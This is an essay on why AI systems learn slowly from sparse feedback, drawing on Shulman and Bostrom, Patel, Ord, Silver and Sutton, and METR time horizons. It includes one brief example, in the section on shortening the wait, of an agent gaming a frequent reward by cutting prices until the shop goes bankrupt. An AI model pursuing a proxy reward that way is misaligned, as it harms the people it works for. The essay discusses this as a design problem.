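Evolution stores very little information per lifetime. Zador refers to countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Even if there were only one quadrillion, a full genome of 6.2 billion bits would average one bit per 160,000 lives. A small amount of information can still be hard to find. The 20-press combination of the silent lock fits into three bytes, but finding it takes half a million episodes on average.

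### Running evolution again

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They distinguish two arguments. The first is that blind evolution produced intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers should be able to solve it in their own way. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, compared this to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The second is that engineers could run an artificial version of evolution on a fast enough computer.

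For the second argument, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. There are about 10^19 insects in the world. With 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons between them, and another factor of ten allows for all other animals. The cost of simulating a neuron ranges from a few operations per second in very abstract models to about 10^10 in the most detailed ones. To squeeze a billion years of evolution into a single year, a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (The lower figure looks too low, since 10^25 neurons at one operation per second each, sped up a billion times, already require 10^34.)

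The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. If computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, as they had recently, a century of progress would only just reach the bottom of the range. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, which estimated the computation needed for training from several biological comparisons, used evolution's total computation as a kind of upper limit. This use is now mostly of historical interest, because developers trained current models on text that people had already written.

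An engineer would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Much of evolution acted on traits such as immune systems and cell chemistry, and it often selected against intelligence, since a large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature. Engineers could select directly for reasoning in a simple artificial world. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to tell which. The estimate is too uncertain to support a forecast, but it does rule out a straightforward simulation of natural history. Physical robots would not solve the problem, since they might need millions of years at the pace of the real world.

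### What our existence can show

These figures assume that evolution on Earth was typical, but people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. If it evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, its inhabitants would still find that their own ancestors had evolved intelligence, just as they would in a universe full of intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it means that our existence alone does not show that intelligence evolves easily.

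How much we can still conclude depends on an unsettled question about probability, which a coin toss can illustrate. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that your room number is 10 or lower.

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in a low-numbered room after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so if you see a low room number, the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with many observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the number. Seeing a low number then cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

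The self-indication assumption strongly favours a universe in which intelligence evolves often, because such a universe contains far more observers like us. If easy and hard evolution seemed equally likely beforehand, the assumption makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Almost no evidence could overcome that factor, and some people will take this as a reason to reject the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist.

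If we accept only the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Abilities that evolved several times are the best candidates, because our existence did not require them to evolve more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed good memories and learned to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, bend wire into hooks, and elephants also use tools.

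So complex learning was probably not the hard part, at least once animals had nervous systems. But nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, appeared only once and may have required extraordinary luck. There could also be a difficult step between a crow's intelligence and a person's. Other species have not taken that step, but this is weak evidence that it is hard, since the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular reasons it might be hard.

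This affects any attempt to use evolution as an upper limit on the computation needed to produce intelligence. If only one in a thousand Earth-like planets produces intelligence, an engineer who copied the process should expect to need a thousand runs. Blind trial and error did produce intelligence, but we do not know how many failures on other planets to include in the total computation.

### Is evolution a form of pre-training?

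Pre-training leaves a network with a complete set of weights that encode many particular facts. Moravec described evolution similarly when he wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the parts of the brain that control sensing and movement. Patel rejects the comparison between evolution and pre-training because the genome is so small. He thinks evolution found something closer to the settings of the learning process, along with the loss functions, which define what the brain tries to achieve or predict. He credits the emphasis on loss functions to the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. In this account, evolution resembles the outer loop of meta-learning, and the equivalent of training the parameters happens during life.

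Zador's position lies between these two. He also describes evolution as an outer loop around learning, but stresses that it supplies particular behaviours as well as ways to learn. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate, or as inaccurate, a name for training artificial networks as "supervised learning", because training a network from random weights has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and its own lifetime. Engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually pass on most of its connections, whereas evolution can pass on only what the genome can encode.

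The outer loop seems the best overall comparison for evolution, given how little the genome can store, but the burrowing mice show that it is incomplete. Evolution's signal also differs from that of pre-training. A language model gets a correction at every token, whereas evolution gets, in effect, one result per lifetime, the number of offspring. In this respect evolution is more like reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end of a very long episode. Childhood, with its constant stream of things to predict, has more in common with pre-training.

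If evolution mostly supplied learning rules and drives, engineers might be able to find some of them without repeating evolution's search. Curiosity is one example. Agent57, which beat the standard human benchmark score in all 57 Atari games it was tested on, used rewards for novelty to explore games in which points are rare. According to the LessWrong essay, some drives are probably this simple, while others are so closely adapted to human life that a machine would have to use computation to learn them again. The essay gives more weight to the brain's size and to planning with a learned model, and it predicts that most further savings in data will require more computation per example.

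Patel's best argument against explaining the gap by earlier training is that the gap remains after that training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but developers still collect work from hundreds of experts to teach a pre-trained model a single skill. The essay replies that such a model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context. Both observations are accurate, but the model loses what it learned when the context ends, whereas the programmer still knows the language a year later.

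Byrnes proposes a fairer test than any ratio, in which a learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, including games, videos and books, and then thirty hours of driving lessons. He says that no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way, because companies would have used one that could, as it would be far easier than what they do now. The essay agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of real driving. If the car drove day and night, that would be nearly 600 times as long as a teenager's thirty hours of lessons, but only about an eighth of the teenager's life.

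## Arguments and forecasts about the speed of progress

If a network needed two years of driving to learn the skill, a car maker would have to train it only once and could then copy it into every car it sold. A thousand cars driving day and night could complete the two years in less than a day, but they would all be using the same beginner's policy, so none could build on what the others had just learned. How much slow learning delays general agents therefore depends on how many important tasks allow parallel practice, and on how often a learner must see the result of one attempt before it can usefully make the next.

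### The case that slow learning is a bottleneck

Roitblat objected to "Reward is enough" on grounds of time, telling TechTalks that trial and error with a deadline resembles the monkeys who would eventually type any given text if they typed forever. The comparison suits a search without clues, such as the silent combination lock, but not one in which partial success is visible. In an essay for TechTalks, he added that rewards can only select among behaviours that something else supplies. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the alternation of turns and a search procedure, and he saw no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. Pre-training gives a language model a much richer supply of behaviours, but the objection still applies wherever the pre-trained model almost never succeeds.

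Patel thinks developers get round this problem by buying examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he doubts that AI companies have made training much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks they have mostly widened and improved the data. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen right answers that a model already finds occasionally, so the companies pay experts for worked examples. Patel points to advertisements from Mercor and Surge, which recruit people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draft market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

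Patel also cites a finding by the research organisation Epoch that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He concludes that data drive most progress, because competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers but can't copy its training tricks that way. This inference is weak, since training methods also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

His follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that to train a model on a task, developers must be able to replay the task as well as check the result with a program. For programming, they can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same software project, but they can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Building a business or winning an election is even harder to train on, because the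 result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the election with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered.

GRPO shows why replaying the same situation matters so much to current methods. It scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same situation. If a situation occurs only once, that average equals the attempt's own reward, so the score is always zero. PPO can learn from single attempts, but only if its learned predictions of reward are good.

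Ord expects the shortage of feedback to narrow what models learn. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari agents would carry over what they learned from one game to others, but that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The company had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training gave early language models broader abilities, some of which their developers discovered only after release, because the text covered thousands of subjects that the developers had no particular interest in, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. Ord predicted in October 2025 that reinforcement learning would produce fewer such surprises, and that progress on the benchmarks developers aim for would mean less than it once did.

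### A thousand updates, one month apart

Suppose a model needs 1,000 updates to learn a task, and each update requires the results of attempts made with the previous version. If an attempt lasts ten minutes, the updates take about a week. If it lasts a month, they take 83 years. The table excludes computation time and also includes 20 and 7,400 updates, two numbers from the language-model experiments. Training on one number-theory problem had already produced a large gain after 20 steps, and Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 7,400 steps.

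| Time until a result arrives | 20 updates | 1,000 updates | 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7 days | 51 days |
| One day | 20 days | 2.7 years | 20 years |
| One month | 20 months | 83 years | 617 years |

Running 1,000 copies in parallel would produce a million attempts instead of 1,000, but the 1,000 updates would still take 83 years. The extra attempts make each update more accurate, because luck averages out, so the model may need fewer updates. But researchers still can't tell how the improved version will perform until it makes its own attempts.

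A developer could also stagger the attempts by starting a new batch every day. After the first month, results would arrive daily, and 1,000 updates would take under three years. But each update would use results from a policy about thirty versions old, and any new mistakes would still take a month to show. However many attempts run at once, at most twelve successive rounds a year can build on the results of earlier rounds. Old data are still often useful, as QT-Opt's stored grasps were.

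The 83-year figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the model learns nothing until the month is over, makes only one update from each batch, and needs a thousand rounds. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who called one bit a month "a slow way to make progress" for a model learning to run month-long projects. A developer running many projects in parallel would collect far more than one bit a month, but would wait just as long for each result.

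### Ways to shorten the wait

Intermediate feedback is the most direct remedy for slow final results. Tests on a software project can run every few minutes, and the owner of a new shop can count sales every evening. If daily signals reliably predicted the final result, 1,000 rounds would take less than three years, even if run one after another. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list dozens of signals available without an expert's judgement, including costs, error rates, exam results and sales.

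A frequent signal can mislead an agent, though. If the reward comes from daily sales, the agent may learn to cut prices until the shop goes bankrupt. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines several signals into one reward and adjusts the combination when users say they are dissatisfied. This lets a small amount of human feedback guide much more learning, but users may take months to notice that something is wrong. Some signals are also inherently slow. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a science agent tries to reduce global warming and receives rewards based on measured carbon dioxide. No single project would change the level in the atmosphere enough for the agent to tell whether it had helped.

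Simulators shorten the wait much more where developers can build them. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more. Another program checked each step, so AlphaProof didn't have to wait for a mathematician. To train models to use computers, developers can build copies of Slack, Gmail and other applications. Patel says this still takes a lot of human labour, but should become much easier once models can write faithful copies themselves. Rebuilding a complicated application would also give the models good practice in programming.

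A copy of a shopping site contains the buttons and checkout rules but not the customers of a new business, whose reactions a founder most needs to learn about. Developers could have language models play the customers, but an agent trained this way learns the models' predictions of what people want. Similarly, an agent can design drug molecules in a simulator, but the trials that show whether a drug works in patients still take years.

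Developers might avoid slow tasks by training models on short ones and relying on transfer. According to Patel, the large AI companies are mainly betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to plan, recover from mistakes and cope with ambiguity, and will then be able to do the same over months. Patel's test is whether such a model could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own judgement on how to win a Senate seat in Texas in 1948, or could have built SpaceX if someone had given it $100 million in 2002.

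Patel doubts that skill at planning carries over from short tasks to long ones, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, remarked that a model may do worse when it has to handle longer texts than it met in training. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this. Trouble with long texts is a technical fault that training on longer texts may correct, and it is little evidence about whether planning skill carries over. A better reason for doubt is that short tasks seldom teach a learner which early decisions turn out badly a year later.

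The remaining option is for the model to learn within a session. New employees often need six months before they are worth their salary, and an optimist can argue that a model could keep its first six months in its context. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour for human language intake, six months of work (125 eight-hour days) comes to 2 million words. Adding one screen a minute, each the size of an ARC-AGI-3 grid, would take about 246 million more characters, roughly twenty times as many as the words contain.

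A model that could learn a month-long task within five attempts would need five months, about as long as a person might take. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that models can learn this quickly in games. But developers train this ability with huge numbers of tasks, which they cannot do with month-long ones. They have to use short tasks, so learning within a session also depends on transfer from short tasks to long ones.

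Patel also objects that models lose what they learn while serving users. That work takes between 30 and 50 per cent of an AI company's computation, by his estimate, and does almost nothing to improve the model, although it reveals what people want and what mistakes the model makes. Keeping every user's history in context would take more and more memory, so he thinks the lessons must eventually go into the weights, where learning also compresses them. Written notes can preserve some lessons, such as the rule about ice in MazeBench that GPT-6 Astra kept in a program, but a salesperson's sense of when a customer is about to walk away would be much harder to write down.

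### Paying for training once

Some people accept that training is inefficient but think this matters little, because a developer trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions. If experts and computation for one skill cost $50 million, that comes to five cents per session over a billion sessions. Patel accepts the point for common office work. A model can read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer and then work on many projects at once. It would be absurd to train a person who needed that much reading, because one lifetime is too short for it and the person could then work on only one project at a time.

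Rare skills cost more per firm because fewer firms share the cost. If only ten firms need a skill, each has to pay $5 million. Knowledge of one firm's customers, unwritten rules and old software is useful only to that firm, and much of it goes out of date. Jobs vary in how much they depend on such knowledge. Patel says the tasks of bank tellers and travel agents were predictable enough for machines to take over long before language models, and thinks that software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day.

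Sharing the cost also does not shorten the delay. A company can divide $50 million among a billion sessions, but if the training takes 83 years, everyone still has to wait that long. The argument works best for tasks that are common and quick to practise, where sample efficiency was least important anyway.

A related reply is that computation can substitute for data, as it does for Atari agents such as BBF and EfficientZero. Optimists expect the same on a larger scale, and point out that problems once considered fundamental in language processing were solved by training larger models. More computation can help a learner extract more from its observations and work out their consequences, but it can't supply an observation that nobody has made, such as whether people will pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. A founder's agent could use computation to choose a more informative market test,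 so that it needed fewer tests, but each test would still take as long.

### Experience as the main source of data

Silver and Sutton see learning from experience as the way past the limits of human data. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that a model that imitates people or depends on their approval cannot go far beyond them. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions produces new data, which become more useful as the agent improves. They want such agents to learn from one long stream of experience, choose their own actions, receive rewards from the world and plan with a model of how the world responds. For example, a health assistant might follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and predict how the person would react to a suggestion before making it.

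To explain how agents could learn fast enough, Silver and Sutton point to value functions, exploration driven by curiosity or optimism, learned models, and planning in units larger than single actions. These ideas are established, but Silver and Sutton say researchers still have to develop versions that work over long streams of experience. They don't estimate how much experience an agent would need. They accept that real-world learning takes time and see this as a possible safety benefit. A drug trial cannot finish overnight, for example, so the need for physical experience may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

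How much this constraint slows progress varies by field. It hardly slows mathematics done with a proof checker. Its effect on AI research is intermediate, since small experiments finish in minutes but training a leading model can take months.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin say the company is building a "superlearner" that learns everything from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", without pre-training or imitation. The chip maker NVIDIA is helping the company design hardware and software for a system that has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops. The company thus aims to overcome slow learning by using computers to generate experience quickly and in large amounts.

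This repeats the approach that worked for AlphaZero, on a far larger scale. Reinforcement learning became practical for language models mainly because they already succeeded sometimes when it began, and this approach gives up that advantage. A learner that predicts everything it observes gets much more information than the reward alone provides, so the plan has some chance of working. But the designers would have to build a world rich enough to teach general abilities, and what the agent learned there would have to work outside it. Investors find the idea promising. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports a valuation of $5 billion, though that is not evidence of how fast the system learns.

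### A world larger than any simulator

Sutton now disagrees with part of this approach. He and his former student Khurram Javed, who together founded Oak Lab in Toronto, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which they published in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. If so, neither an agent nor a simulator can hold a complete account of the world.

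*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the argument that the world grows more complex as computers grow more powerful. For example, a market simulator built on last year's prices leaves out the traders who have since started to use AI agents, and by the time a bigger simulator is built, the agents are more capable too. The paper also describes an opposing view, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks trained on different data converge on a shared picture of reality. If that picture became accurate enough, an agent trained entirely in a learned simulator could start work in the real world without further practice.

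Both views could be right about different tasks. A simulator was good enough to train OpenAI's robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, but Luo and colleagues thought that whipping a block out of a Jenga tower was too complex to simulate. The big world hypothesis is most convincing where the environment includes other learners that react to the agent.

An agent in a world too big to remember should keep learning for as long as it acts. For example, a courier might work in a city of 10,000 streets, remember only 100 of them, and move to a new district every week. If its memory were fixed, it would be lost nearly everywhere. If it replaced old streets with new ones as it moved, it could know its way around most of the time. Continual learning therefore makes fast learning more important. A courier that needs one day to learn a district is competent for six days out of seven, but one that needs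 ten days has to move before it has finished learning.

Theorists have tried to state the idea precisely. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that a good test environment should reward extra capacity without diminishing returns, and that the best agent of any limited size should never stop learning in it. It splits such an agent's average error into two parts, which roughly correspond to forgetting useful knowledge and losing the ability to learn. *The World Is Bigger!* treats the agent as part of the environment it is trying to predict. This constrains the agent whatever its capacity, so researchers don't need to impose a size limit by hand.

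*The OaK Architecture* (2025), from Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton works, describes his proposed design, OaK. Every component learns continually, and the agent learns a separate step size for each weight. The step size determines how far one observation moves the weight. At 0.1, an estimate reflects roughly the last ten observations, and at 0.001 roughly the last thousand. An agent that learned to use small steps for stable facts and large ones for changing facts could adapt to a new street without forgetting how to walk. An OaK agent also picks out useful features of the world, practises bringing each one about, learns a model of that behaviour's effects, and plans with these models. Planning in units such as "get to the station" takes far fewer steps than planning every footstep.

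These mechanisms address the right problem, but Sutton says that parts of the design can't be finished until there is a reliable way to make deep networks learn continually. He says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. That algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units, much as BBF resets whole layers. But according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says that it needs fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab wants to eventually build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan while it acts, using 20 watts of power.

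Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs and Core Automation, a company founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, are also looking for ways to let systems keep learning. Their plans suggest that some people with inside knowledge of current training do not expect larger models and longer contexts to be enough.

### Predictions and results so far

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In October 2025, Ord used METR's estimate that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. At the rate Ord used, the best model would have reached about seven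 hours by March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that month, reached at least 16 hours.

Longer tasks did not slow progress in this field, although each rollout took longer and its final verdict carried at most one bit. This is consistent with Ord's prediction, because METR mostly tests software work, which developers train for heavily, and he expected results in such work to stay strong. Newman's worry about one bit a month is less convincing, because the horizon measures human working time, and an agent may finish a month of human programming in a day. At that speed, a thousand rounds would take less than three years, and probably much less with tests that measure partial success.

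METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. A model that succeeds half the time is also not ready to work unsupervised. A correction in March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 89 days, the rate METR measured from 2024 onwards, it would reach a working month around January 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, the rate for the full series since 2019, it would get there a year later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that, if the trend holds, AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. Ord, according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects "appreciable slowing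 in 2027+". Reaching a working month by either date would not show how well models will do at work where feedback from the world is slow.

Computer use should be a good test of Patel's argument about replay, because its results are easy to check but its environments are hard to copy. He says that progress there has been much slower than in programming and mathematics. This is an informal observation, and he says the slow progress may also be due to the lack of good multimodal data in pre-training and the speed at which video fills up the context. His forecast is more informative. He expects rapid progress in computer use once models can build faithful copies of websites, and continued difficulty in fields where nobody can build a copy. If models soon became equally good at computer use and at work in those fields, the lack of replay could not have been the main obstacle.

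The evidence on Ord's forecast of narrower gains is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and found that it improved on BoxNet, which is real transfer, though the model still failed nine times out of ten. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar text games also suggest fairly broad learning. But the developers who buy data for Word files and securities filings evidently do not expect practice in mathematics to be enough for that work.

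Many outcomes are consistent with both views. If next year's models prepare tax returns well, optimists can credit general problem-solving skill, while Patel can reply that the developer paid accountants for examples and built a copy of the filing system. No one could determine which explanation is correct without the developer's training records. Rising revenue is equally ambiguous, because models can earn money from common tasks whether or not they learn efficiently. A model's failure to run a profitable company would not prove that it learns slowly either, because most human founders also fail.

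A more informative experiment would have a model and a new employee work for six months at a firm whose procedures appear in no training data, and compare their results each month. If the model kept pace with its weights frozen, learning within a session would be enough for that kind of work. If it improved for a few weeks and then stalled while the employee kept improving, that would be good evidence for Patel and Sutton's view that the weights need to change as well.
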